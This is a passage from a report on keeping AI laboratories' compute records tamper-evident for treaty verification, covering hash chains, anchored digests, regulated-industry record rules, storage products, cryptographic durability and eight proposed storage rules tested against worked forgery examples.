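Their work also emphasizes that somebody has to do the audits. A dishonest laboratory could maintain two trees, one listing 4,096 chips for its own staff and one listing 512 for the inspector. Each tree would pass every check, and the deception would be discovered only if the staff and the inspector compared roots.

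### Locating the change in time

An anchored digest shows that something changed, but not when or, with thousands of entries, where. *Tamper Detection in Audit Logs* (Snodgrass, Yao and Collberg, 2004) has the database store extra hash-based information, which a separate program, the validator, uses to check whether anyone has corrupted the audit log. In slides on later work, Pavlou and Snodgrass summarize the routine as hashing the data that transactions change, notarizing the result and checking it periodically. The notary is an outside service that records each digest and when it arrived.

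In *Forensic Analysis of Database Tampering*, Pavlou and Snodgrass (2008) then used the pattern of failed checks to work out when the tampering happened and which data it affected. Suppose the laboratory sends the notary a chain digest at the end of every second day, and the validator recomputes all the digests at the end of every fourth day.

| Notarized digest | Check on 23 March | Check on 27 March |
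|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Matches | Matches |
| 4 March | Matches | Fails |
| 6 March | Matches | Fails |
| All later digests | Match | Fail |

The check on 23 March passed and the one on 27 March failed, so somebody changed the data in the four days between. The 2 March digest still matches but the 4 March digest doesn't, so the earliest changed entry dates from 3 or 4 March. Without relying on the laboratory's clock, the inspector can narrow the search to two days of jobs and four days of logins. Pavlou and Snodgrass draw this result as a rectangle on a "corruption diagram", with the age of the data on one axis and the time of the tampering on the other.

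A single chain locates only the earliest change. If the forger also altered a job from 10 March, the digests from that day on would fail anyway, so the second edit would not stand out. Additional chains that cover separate parts of the data can locate it, but they require computing and notarizing more digests. The 2008 paper compares four algorithms by a measure it calls forensic cost, in the best, worst and average cases. An earlier version, *Forensic analysis of database tampering* (2006), also considers forgers who move an entry's date earlier or later.

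The following table compares the designs when a forger who can write to every file on the server edits job 48213 on 24 March.

| Design | Can an intruder hide the edit? | Can the laboratory hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log | Yes | Yes |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree kept in the laboratory | Yes | Yes |
| Tags with forward integrity | No | Yes, if it kept an early key |
| Digest anchored outside between 3 and 24 March | No | No |

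Several commercial databases now include chains or trees of this kind, but the table is a reason to check where their digests go before checking which design they use.

### False entries, missing endings and late anchors

If a laboratory enters a false count of 512 chips in its job list on 3 March and anchors the entry that evening, every later check will pass. The cryptography guarantees that the entry hasn't changed since then, but it can't show whether the entry was true or whether the laboratory left other jobs unrecorded. Only evidence from outside the job list, such as power use or network traffic, can reveal a false entry or a missing job.

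Truncation, or removing the newest entries, is harder to notice than changing an old one. If the forger deletes job 48214 from the four-entry chain, the remaining three entries end in the digest 2,484, which is correct for a list of three. Removing entries from the end of an honest chain always leaves a valid chain. Tags with forward integrity have the same weakness unless the design also marks the end of the log. *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, a thesis on cryptographic logging, therefore lists detecting truncation among its security requirements.

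An anchored digest that covers job 48214 exposes the deletion, because no list that ends at job 48213 can reproduce that digest. The log could also contain an entry for every hour, even when nothing happens, so that a shortened list would stop too early. But the laboratory could blame a crash for the missing hours, and a storage owner could write new hourly entries after the cut.

Everything recorded since the last anchoring remains open to this. If the laboratory sends a digest every Sunday and 3 March is a Tuesday, it can change or remove job 48213 until 8 March without creating a mismatch with any digest. The edit of 24 March would come too late. How often inspectors receive digests therefore directly affects security.

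Anchoring cannot prevent destruction either. If a laboratory deletes its whole job list, the inspector can use the digest to prove that a list existed but not to recover its contents.

All these designs also have to be running before the edit. *Establishing Independent Audit Mechanisms for Database Management Systems* points out that in practice investigators need tools that work on poorly configured systems. Carving works on such systems, but it depends on remnants that a storage owner can remove. An anchored digest does not depend on remnants, but it needs preparation.

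### How long the cryptography will last

A treaty might require records to remain checkable for decades, so their hash functions and signatures would have to resist attacks that nobody has found yet. In 2026, AI systems found several new attacks, which affect hashes and signatures differently.

A hash function can fail in two ways. An outsider who wants to replace an existing job list must find a different list with the same digest, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts with SHA-256. A laboratory can instead prepare two lists with the same digest before anchoring either, then show whichever suits it. Finding such a pair, called a collision, takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. That is still infeasible, but researchers have found practical collisions in the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. In an October guide, Valsorda advises against both and judges SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, "still fine". The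 US National Security Agency (NSA) specifies SHA-384 or SHA-512 for its own suite of algorithms (Stern 2026, conference slides).

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks certain problems about structured lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). SHA-2 does not use lattices, so the result does not directly affect hash chains, Merkle trees or digests that an inspector already holds.

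Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, identifies two lattice-based signature schemes that the attack could affect in principle: ML-DSA, the main US standard for signatures designed to resist quantum computers, and the related FN-DSA. The attack gains its advantage only as one dimension of the lattice, its degree, becomes extremely large, while the standardized lattice schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024.

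CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that the new lattice attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest version of ML-DSA. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already infeasible. The group expects improvements to the new attack but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards. The lattice results therefore give no reason to distrust ML-DSA signatures on records today, although a record that must last 30 years shouldn't depend on ML-DSA alone.

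A separate discovery matters more for existing records. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on 5 December that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not published the methods, and they say the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

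Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the algorithms the NSA told operators to look for with those it still accepts. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Two very common signature schemes, ECDSA with the P-256 curve and Ed25519, use curves of this size. The advisory still accepts the older RSA scheme with keys of at least 3,072 bits. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes this as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem behind RSA. RSA is only a stopgap, since a large enough quantum computer would break it. In slides for NIST, Regenscheid (2026) listed RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519, as vulnerable to quantum computers.

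Newer signature schemes are not automatically safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was at risk.

A broken signature scheme affects old records as well as new ones. Suppose a notary signed the laboratory's digest on 8 March 2026 with Ed25519, and in 2031 somebody works out how to compute private keys for that scheme. The laboratory could then sign a false digest in the notary's name and date it 8 March 2026, so a signed receipt from its own files would no longer prove anything. An inspector who had kept the original digest since 2026 could still check the laboratory's records against it, because that comparison requires no signature.

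A notary can protect old receipts by signing them again with a newer scheme before the old one fails. It can also use two schemes with different mathematical foundations, as CIRG recommends for cryptographic systems generally. One of the two could be SLH-DSA, a NIST standard whose security depends only on hash functions. The new signatures are larger. Regenscheid gives 2,420 bytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA, against 384 for RSA with 3,072-bit keys. A notary that signs one digest a day would produce less than 1 MB of these ML-DSA signatures a year.

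## How regulated industries keep records from being altered

Few organizations would set up digests or sealed logs in advance unless a law required it. The United States already has such laws for two industries. Stockbrokers must store their business records in a way that preserves the originals. Drug makers that sell there must keep complete test data and a log of any changes to it.

### Write-once storage for stockbrokers

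Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets out how long, and in what form, broker-dealers must keep their records. Broker-dealers are firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. They must keep their main ledgers for six years. They must keep many other records, including messages about the firm's business, for three years, according to the SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003). The list in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.17a–4* (2011) also includes trial balances, financial statements and internal audit papers.

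When the SEC first allowed electronic storage, in 1997, it required write-once storage, which at the time mostly meant CD-ROMs and similar disks that nobody can overwrite. In 2003 it also accepted ordinary disks, provided that built-in controls blocked every change and deletion until the retention period ended and that nobody could turn those controls off. Passwords did not qualify, because they only limit who can alter a record. Digests did not qualify either, and a hash chain alone would not, because neither can restore the original record.

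Brokers complained that they had to maintain a second storage system solely for compliance. Their working databases changed all day, while the write-once system held fixed copies that were hard to search. SEC (2022) acknowledged that its staff rarely asked for those copies. Staff normally took records from the working database and used the write-once copy only when they suspected that someone had altered a record, which is when a second copy is useful to an inspector.

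Since 2023 brokers have been able to choose an audit trail instead. The system must record every change and deletion, when it happened and who was responsible, if anyone was. It must also be able to re-create the original record. If the laboratory's job list had to meet this standard, it could still show 512 chips for job 48213, but the audit trail would have to show the original figure of 4,096, the date of the change (24 March) and an identifier for the forger.

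Several industry groups wanted a looser rule that required only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted a result that examiners could test, for example by asking a firm to produce the original of a changed record.

The rule requires an audit trail only for the final version of a required record. A broker's list of the day's trades may change constantly until evening, and the trail does not have to include those changes. If someone enters a false figure before the list becomes final, the trail will not record the entry.

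The trail can also be kept in the same system as the records, under the same administrators. The rule doesn't require anyone outside the firm to hold a copy or a digest. An application user would find it hard to defeat such a system, but a storage owner could rewrite both the records and the trail together. Write-once storage has a similar limit if the broker owns the disks.

Regulators also check less in advance than they used to. Until the 2022 amendments, a broker had to notify its examining authority before adopting electronic storage. It also had to supply a statement that the storage met the rule's conditions, which is no longer required (FINRA, 2022). The older system had not prevented long lapses. In 2016 FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for failing to keep records in write-once form, in most cases for prolonged periods.

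### Who can fetch the records

A regulator also needs a way to obtain records from a firm that does not cooperate. Until the 2022 amendments, every broker that stored records electronically had to hire an outside party that could download them and that promised in writing to give them to the regulators if the broker failed to. A senior executive of the broker can now make that promise instead, which is cheaper but leaves the regulator relying on someone who works for the firm.

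In October 2025, SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, asked the SEC to go further and drop the outside-access promise. Its letter claimed that the regulator had rarely if ever used the promise, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* (2025).

Cloud companies had a different objection. They often cannot read the customer records on their servers, so they could not promise to hand over complete copies. The SEC now lets them promise only to help as far as they can and not to obstruct access. This option is open only to brokers that can reach their records without the cloud company's help, including help with decryption.

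None of these promises proves that a record is genuine. An outside party who first downloads the job list in April gets the figure 512.

### Audit trails in medicine laboratories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies heavily on medicine makers' own test results. Its 1997 rule on electronic records (21 CFR Part 11) requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that records the date and time of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier value, and the maker must keep the trail at least as long as the record. For most finished medicines, the maker must keep a batch's production and testing records until at least a year after the batch expires.

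The FDA said in 2003 guidance that it would use discretion in enforcing several parts of its electronic records rule, 21 CFR Part 11, including the audit trail requirement. Other regulations still require laboratories to keep complete test data.

The European Union's equivalent is Annex 11 of its guide to good manufacturing practice. The 2011 version asks manufacturers to consider an audit trail based on a risk assessment. A draft revision would require audit trails that stay on and that no user can edit. If an administrator could switch off a trail or change the system's clock, the trail would have to record the action. The draft came out on 7 July 2025, and companies could comment until 7 October (*Annex 11 Draft*, 2025). By mid-2026 the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments and expected to finish its review over the summer, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*.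 The 2011 version applies until a final text replaces it.

The FDA publishes warning letters about serious violations, and some of them describe how laboratories got rid of unwelcome data. In July 2014 it wrote to Trifarma, an Italian maker of active drug ingredients. The company had deleted all the electronic raw data from its liquid chromatography tests, which measure what a sample contains, for every ingredient it had released to the US market. The software had no audit trail, and it let staff alter or delete data.

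A June 2016 letter to Chongqing Lummy Pharmaceutical, in China, describes more active deception. Analysts repeated tests without justification and deleted data. They also used administrator privileges and passwords to change the clock on the testing computers, which altered the apparent order of the tests. The administrator of the Moscow doping database used the same method two years later.

The analysts in Chongqing needed only an application user's access to do their jobs, but with administrator passwords they could alter the evidence of their own work. In guidance from 2018, the FDA recommends giving the administrator's role to people who are not responsible for the content of the records. This helps against a dishonest analyst but much less against a dishonest company, because the analyst and the administrator have the same employer.

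### Object locks and their two modes

Software companies sell products meant to satisfy rules like these. The SEC does not certify storage products, and much of what outsiders know about how well these products prevent alteration comes from the companies' own documentation.

An object lock is write-once storage in a cloud service, where each stored file is called an object. In Amazon's S3 service, the customer sets a retention date for a file and chooses between two modes. The table is based on Amazon's documentation.

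| Attempt before the retention date | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user deletes the locked file | Fails | Fails |
| An administrator with a special permission deletes it | Succeeds | Fails |
| The account's most powerful user shortens the retention period | Succeeds | Fails |
| The customer closes the whole account | The file is eventually lost | The file is eventually lost |

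In governance mode, the lock protects records from accidents and ordinary staff, but an administrator with the right permission can remove it. In compliance mode, no user of the account can remove it. The customer can still destroy everything by closing the account, but an inspector would almost certainly notice.

A lock protects one version of a file but not the file's name, so on 24 March the forger can upload a new job list under the same name, with 512 chips for job 48213. Anyone who downloads the file in the usual way gets the new list. The locked version, which lists 4,096 chips, is still there, but an inspector has to ask for all versions to see it. Amazon's clock dates each version, so a false clock in the laboratory would not help the forger.

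Amazon owns the storage and controls the disks, the software and that clock, so its customers have to trust it not to make exceptions. This works reasonably well when the laboratory and the cloud company are independent, but poorly when they are the same company.

### Locked snapshots and a protected clock

An organization that runs its own storage can lock whole snapshots. The obvious way to defeat such a lock is to change the system clock. If the laboratory locks its snapshot of 3 March for 60 days, the lock ends on 2 May. On 24 March, a system administrator could set the clock ahead 40 days, to 3 May, so that the lock expires, then delete the snapshot and set the clock back.

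The storage company NetApp uses a second clock, called the ComplianceClock, so that changing a system's ordinary clock has no effect on its data locks. An administrator starts the ComplianceClock once from the ordinary clock, and it then runs separately. NetApp says that administrators cannot change it while the system holds locked data.

The protected clock's accuracy depends on how it was first set. If an administrator set it two months ahead, a lock with a fixed end date would expire two months early. An inspector can check for this by comparing the protected clock with an outside one.

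NetApp offers two levels of protection for locked files. The weaker one, Enterprise, lets a specially authorized administrator delete a file before its retention period ends, while the stronger one, Compliance, does not. A storage owner can defeat both levels by removing the disks. Destroying the disks would be conspicuous, but the owner could set up a second system with its own newly started clock and fill it with false records, which would be less noticeable.

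### Ledger tables in SQL Server

Microsoft's SQL Server database has offered ledger tables since its 2022 release. When someone changes a row in an updatable ledger table, the database moves the old version to a history table, along with the numbers of the transactions that created and replaced it. It also links all transactions in a hash chain.

If a database administrator changes the record for job 48213 with an ordinary command, the old value, 4,096, stays in the history table. Microsoft says nobody can convert a ledger table back to an ordinary one. If the administrator drops the table, the database renames it instead of deleting it.

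A system administrator can bypass these rules by editing the database files directly. Microsoft says that a later check against an earlier digest will detect such an edit, but does not claim that the ledger prevents it. SQL Server can send digests automatically to write-once storage or to a separate ledger service in Microsoft's cloud, or an administrator can save them manually. If all the digests stay in the laboratory, whoever controls the storage can defeat the check.

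A storage owner could alter the database software on the laboratory's server so that the integrity check always passed. An inspector should therefore restore a backup on another machine, with a clean copy of SQL Server, and check it against digests that the laboratory could not have replaced.

### Sealed system logs in systemd

Most Linux servers use systemd, a collection of basic system software that includes the system journal. The journal can seal its entries using the forward integrity described earlier, with keys that change every 15 minutes by default. Sealing starts only after an administrator runs a setup command to generate the keys. The command also displays a verification key, which the administrator is supposed to store on another device.

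The usual limits of forward integrity apply. An intruder with system administrator access can still change entries made since the last seal. A laboratory administrator who kept the verification key can use it to compute the sealing keys and reseal a forged log.

Faults in the software can matter as much as who holds the key. In 2023 researchers reported three problems in systemd 253. An attacker could hide sealed entries from some views of the log. They could also cut entries off the end and resume sealing, or change past entries, without causing an error in the integrity check. The developers reportedly denied that any of these was a security vulnerability. An inspector should try these attacks on the version the laboratory used before trusting a clean result.

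### When the ledger service closes

Amazon's Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) kept a permanent history of every change in a hash chain. According to Amazon, customers could not alter or delete past entries. The service opened to all customers in September 2019. Amazon announced in July 2024 that it would end the service, and closed it on 31 July 2025.

QLDB lasted less than six years, a shorter time than the SEC requires brokers to keep their main ledgers. A broker that recorded a trade there on the first day would still have had to keep the record when the service shut down.

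Customers could export their history before the deadline. Amazon suggested moving to Aurora PostgreSQL, an ordinary database service without a built-in hash chain. Anyone who moved only the current rows lost the old values and the proof that nobody had changed them. To keep that proof, a customer had to save the exported blocks in their original form, an earlier digest, and a program that could recompute the digest from the blocks.

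Records that must last decades will probably be moved to new systems several times, and each move can hide a real edit. An outside party can guard against this by checking the old chain against its last digest just before the move and taking a digest of the new system just after it. Both digests should cover the same list of entries in the same format so that the party can compare them.

### Emails without a retention date

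A lock protects only the data it is applied to. In June 2023 the SEC penalized J.P. Morgan Securities for deleting about 47 million electronic messages dating from the first four months of 2018 from roughly 8,700 mailboxes. NYU's *J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* quotes these figures from the SEC's order.

The firm deleted the emails by mistake. Its staff were clearing old data and believed that the system would block the deletion of anything less than three years old. The company that ran the archive had confirmed this in writing, according to a law firm's account on JD Supra. But it had not applied the retention setting to one email domain, NBC Chicago reported, citing the order. The firm discovered the loss only in October 2019, when a team gathering evidence for legal cases noticed that emails were missing. By then regulators had asked for messages from the period in at least twelve investigations.

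To guard against this, the SEC had suggested in 2003 that systems permanently keep any record that arrives without a retention date. With that default, the archive company's mistake would probably have used extra disk space instead of erasing the emails. The case also shows why written assurances are a poor substitute for a test, which here could have been as simple as trying to delete one message from each domain.

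### Conversations outside the archive

The largest failure of the SEC's regime involved messages that were never preserved, and had little to do with storage. From at least January 2018 to November 2020, employees of J.P. Morgan Securities regularly discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm kept none of it. The practice was firm-wide and fairly open. The SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021) notes that it included managing directors and other senior supervisors, who were responsible for enforcing the rules. The firm paid a $125 million penalty.

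Regulators call these off-channel communications, and they turned out to be common across the industry. In January 2025, twelve more firms, including units of Blackstone, KKR and Charles Schwab, agreed to pay a combined $63.1 million. The SEC's *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025) again mentions supervisors and senior managers. SEC (2026) counts 95 such actions since its 2022 fiscal year, with $2.3 billion in penalties.

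Every message in a broker's archive could be genuine and unaltered, but the archive could still lack important conversations that took place on private phones. An application user needs no special access to move a conversation to a private phone. Any evidence of it would be outside the archive, for instance on the other person's phone.

The SEC has since changed its view of how much missing messages matter. In 2021, its enforcement officials said that J.P. Morgan's missing messages had hindered several investigations and that some evidence was permanently lost. In 2026, under new leadership, the SEC described the whole series of cases as a misallocation of resources that had identified no direct harm to investors. The two statements are compatible, since a lost message can obstruct an investigation without costing an investor any money, but they lead to very different levels of enforcement.

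The rule itself may also become narrower. Brokers have to keep messages about their "business as such", a phrase that has been in the rule, undefined, since 1961, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. The SEC's spring 2026 agenda lists a revision of this requirement as deregulatory.

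## Storage rules a treaty could require

Brokers and drug makers answer to a regulator that can fine them, but a treaty on AI would need storage rules for laboratories in countries that distrust one another. Existing proposals for verifying such a treaty cover which records inspectors need in more detail than how a laboratory should store them.

### Records in the existing proposals

Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that AI chips keep evidence of their own work. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause the chip, copy its share of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to the laboratory's storage, and compute a digest of the copy. The digest would go either into on-chip memory that only this software can write to, or to a server the inspectors trust, which must acknowledge it before the chip resumes work. The laboratory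 would also store a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors could later demand the weights used to compute a digest and test whether the transcript would have produced them.

This design protects the weights well against alteration but does not stop a laboratory from losing them. Shavit argues that refusing to cooperate would itself indicate guilt, as in a financial audit, but if a disk fails a week before the inspection, it is harder to tell whether that was an accident or a refusal to cooperate.

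*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting. Operators keep a registry of what their chips did, inspectors confirm parts of it, and the operators then argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run. One way to confirm an entry is to repeat part of the job in a data centre that both sides trust. The paper focuses on checking the registry and doesn't specify how operators should store it.

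*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses storage, mainly with the aim of preventing leaks. Its options include keeping data for only a few days, letting customers hold their own logs, and storing a small random sample. A few days may be enough if inspectors check the data immediately. But the forger changed the entry for job 48213 after three weeks, and the laboratory would have deleted the supporting data well before then.

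In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose that a laboratory give inspectors digests of many pieces of data, from which the inspectors would choose a few for it to reveal. They suggest using several hash functions in parallel, so that a weakness in one would not make the digests worthless. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the inspectors likewise hold digests of network traffic, while the laboratory stores the traffic itself for a required period, which the paper leaves negotiators to set.

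*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes a more immediate proposal that relies on records cloud companies already have. Twice a year, the companies would report each customer's computing use, based on allocation logs, billing records and usage data. But each company compiles these records itself, so it could edit them months before anyone outside saw them. Inspectors would also have to cope with different log formats. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, finds that no single standard for audit formats or for sharing logs between organizations has been widely adopted.

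Political interest in verification grew in 2026. Willison (2026) reports that 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a July letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fortune (2026) linked the letter to the need to verify that a slowdown is happening. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on laboratories to agree on a framework for pacing their work (New York State Assembly, 2026). These requests are general, and they leave details such as how long a laboratory must keep a log file to later negotiators.

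### What nuclear operators have to record

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) calls accountancy a cornerstone of this work. Countries declare what material they have, and the agency compares the declarations with what its inspectors find and with other information.

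Operators must also keep the evidence behind the declared totals. CustomsMobile's *§ 75.23*, a copy of the US rule, lists the operating records for each "material balance area", a zone whose nuclear material the operator must account for. These records include the data behind every change in the material's quantity or composition, calibration data for tanks and instruments, and estimates of measurement error. The operator must also describe how it prepared and carried out each physical inventory.

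An AI laboratory could keep similar records: a job list showing how it used its chips, calibration records for its power meters and clocks, and an inventory of its equipment. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes such inventories for data centres, including their data storage units. An inspector with a list of every disk can notice when one is missing. Krawec rates the idea as hard to achieve soon because no international body has the power to demand the lists.

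A treaty on AI needs stricter rules about altering records than a treaty on uranium does, because inspectors cannot recount chip-hours after they have been used. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA commonly responds to some ambiguous findings by establishing a facility's physical inventory again, which is slow and expensive but possible because the material is still there. Inspectors under an AI treaty can repeat part of a job if the laboratory has kept its code and data, but otherwise they depend on records made at the time.

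### Eight rules

The following rules would apply only to the databases and servers that hold a laboratory's job list, chip allocation and billing records.

**Log archive.** The laboratory would close its write-ahead log file at least every five minutes and copy it to a second machine. It would also make a full backup every week, to provide a starting point for replaying the log. It could not use a database whose log cannot be archived.

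**Locked snapshots.** The storage system takes a snapshot every midnight and refuses to delete it for two years.

**Forwarded logs.** Servers number their log entries and immediately send them to a machine run by the treaty's inspectorate, which timestamps them using its own clock. When a server has nothing to log, it still sends an entry every minute, so that inspectors can tell if it stops sending.

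**Lodged digests.** The laboratory sends the inspectorate digests of its new log files every hour and a digest of the snapshot every night. The inspectorate passes them to all treaty members, which makes it harder for the laboratory to show different histories to different inspectors. *Cryptographic Verifiability for Voter Registration Systems* (2025) uses a similar arrangement for electoral rolls that has a public board for the digests and needs only one honest auditor in each period.

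**Hash indexes.** A treaty could require the database to have hash indexes on the columns that matter most, such as job numbers, chips and days. Editing those columns directly in the table's file would then leave a mismatch between the table and its index.

**Notice.** The laboratory must announce index rebuilds, table rewrites and migrations two weeks ahead, or within a day in an emergency. Inspectors can copy the old files before the work begins.

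**Preserved keys.** The laboratory keeps the encryption keys for its record disks, including retired disks, which it puts in a sealed store. It splits a spare copy of each key in two, gives one half to the inspectorate and seals the other half at the site. Opening a disk with the spare key requires both halves.

**Disk images.** Inspectors may copy a whole disk as soon as they arrive, including its free space.

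| Rule | Trace it protects | Highest access level it withstands | Main cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log archive | Every change to a row, in order | Database administrator, or system administrator if other staff run the archive | Disk space | A complete history rewritten by a storage owner |
| Locked snapshots | Old values of all records | System administrator | Space for changed blocks | Changes reversed before midnight, replaced disks |
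| Forwarded logs | Commands, logins and clock changes | Storage owner, for entries already sent | A permanent link to the inspectorate | Events that the server never reports |
| Lodged digests | The exact contents of logs and snapshots | Storage owner, for data already covered | A few megabytes a year | Changes before the next digest, destruction |
| Hash indexes | The mismatch left by a direct edit | System administrator without database privileges | Slower writes | Edits through the database, rebuilt indexes |
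| Notice | Old indexes, row versions and disks | None by itself | Delayed maintenance | Secret work that leaves no other trace |
| Preserved keys | Remnants and snapshots on encrypted disks | Storage owner, if the inspectorate can get both halves | Secure custody for years | Destroyed disks |
| Disk images | Remnants, journals and file dates | System administrator | Staff time, risk of leaks | A disk that a storage owner prepared in advance |

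The table shows why a treaty can't include only the rules that are easiest to accept. Log archives, snapshots and indexes preserve the old figure, but a storage owner can tamper with them. The owner can't change lodged digests, but these don't contain the figure. An inspector who wants to prove that someone altered the record of job 48213, and also that the job had used 4,096 chips, needs both kinds of evidence.

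Hash indexes add the least protection, because a forger acting for the laboratory can rebuild them and the lodged digests detect the same edits. They are still worth having because they work without an outside connection and can expose an employee acting alone.

### A year of archived logs

The example database makes 8,000 changes a day. Suppose each one adds 25 kB to the write-ahead log, enough for full copies of three pages and some smaller entries. That comes to 200 MB a day, or 73 GB a year.

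The five-minute rule takes up much more space than the changes themselves. PostgreSQL gives each log file its full 16 MB even when it closes the file early, so the archive grows by 288 files a day:

288 files × 365 days × 16 MB ≈ 1.7 TB a year

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a typical price of €500 for a 28 TB disk in early 2026. At that price, the disk space for one copy of the archive costs about €30. Compression would reduce this, because most of each file is padding.

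A database with 1,000 transactions a second would need more storage. If each transaction added 2 kB, the archive would grow by 63 TB a year and fill three such disks, which would cost €1,500 in total.

The same paper estimates that storing all the network traffic of a data centre with 100,000 chips serving chatbot users would take 1,260 petabytes a year, or about €22.5 million in disks. It calls this a pessimistic upper bound and puts it at under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The job list's archive is about 750,000 times smaller, so disk space is a poor reason for a laboratory not to keep it.

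### Finding altered files by random checks

The archive contains 105,120 log files after a year, and the inspectorate has a digest of each. Suppose a storage owner has altered m of the N files, and an inspector picks n at random and compares them with their digests. The chance of finding at least one altered file is:

P = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n files from N, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that miss every altered file. When the sample is a small part of the archive, P is close to 1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ.

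| Files checked | 1 altered file | 20 altered files | 105 altered files (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 3% | 46% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 105,120 (all) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper on network traffic shows that with the same sample of 3,200, inspectors could detect false reporting on 0.1% of the data with 96% confidence, however much data there is. That would catch a laboratory that hides many small things. But a forger who changes only job 48213 might have to alter just 20 files, one with the original entry and 19 with later copies of its page, and the sample would miss all of them more than half the time.

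A computer that reads 500 MB a second can check the entire 1.7 TB archive in under an hour, so inspectors don't have to sample the digests. Random sampling makes more sense for checks that take more work, such as repeating part of a training run or comparing a job with the building's power records.

### Job 48213 under the rules

Suppose all eight rules are in force by 1 January. On 3 March, the laboratory enters job 48213 with 4,096 chips. The entry is in an archived log file within five minutes, and the inspectorate has that file's digest within about an hour. At midnight, a locked snapshot preserves the row.

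| Forger on 24 March | Method | What exposes the edit | Earliest detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application user or database administrator | An ordinary update to 512 | The forwarded command and the archived log | Within minutes |
| System administrator | Overwriting 4,096 in the table's file | The hash index and the difference between two snapshots | As soon as someone checks the index, or at midnight |
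| Storage owner | Rewriting the log, snapshots and indexes from 3 March onwards | The digests lodged on 3 March | The next full check of the archive |

An inspector could not know before these times. Since a forged update looks like one of the day's 40 or so corrections, the treaty could require a written reason for any change to the chips or days recorded for a finished job. A program at the inspectorate could then flag changes that lack a reason, so that inspectors don't have to find them in April.

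A storage owner could respond by destroying the archive and the snapshots, and the old figure cannot be recovered from a digest of the whole log file. The inspectorate should therefore also hold an encrypted copy of the few most important tables, with the key divided in the same way as the disk keys. A neutral country, or another custodian the laboratory could not pressure, would need to hold the laboratory's half of the key.

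### The Moscow timeline under the rules

If the rules had started on 20 September 2018, when WADA conditionally lifted RUSADA's suspension, and WADA had been the inspectorate, the Moscow laboratory would have had to archive MySQL's binary log. This would have replaced the write-ahead log, which its database did not have.

| Date | What happened | What the rules would have done | When WADA could have known |
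|---|---|---|---|
| 29 June 2016 | Someone deleted more than 1,250 backups | Nothing, since they started later | Only from remnants |
| Between 25 November 2018 and 10 January 2019 | Someone rewrote three messages | Preserved the originals in a snapshot and exposed the changes | By the next midnight |
| 17 December 2018 | The administrator set the clock back to 2015 | Forwarded the event to a machine with a correct clock | Within minutes |
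| 17 December 2018 | He deleted more than 450 backups | Blocked the deletion, if the lock covered existing backups | The same day |
| 8 January 2019 | He replaced the whole database | Exposed a migration without notice | By midnight |
| 16 January 2019 | He formatted a disk in Server One | Given WADA a copy of the disk on arrival | Before the formatting |

WADA could have known about the false clock 24 days before its second team arrived. It would also have had the original test results, which might have saved some of the cases that the deletions damaged. Results that disappeared in 2016 or 2017 would still be missing.

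The Investigative Committee controlled the building and could have disconnected the link on 17 December. WADA would have noticed within minutes that transmissions had stopped, but would then have had to decide whether to believe an explanation such as a broken cable. Early warning would have helped only if the agreement had already specified how to respond to a disconnection.

### Trade secrets

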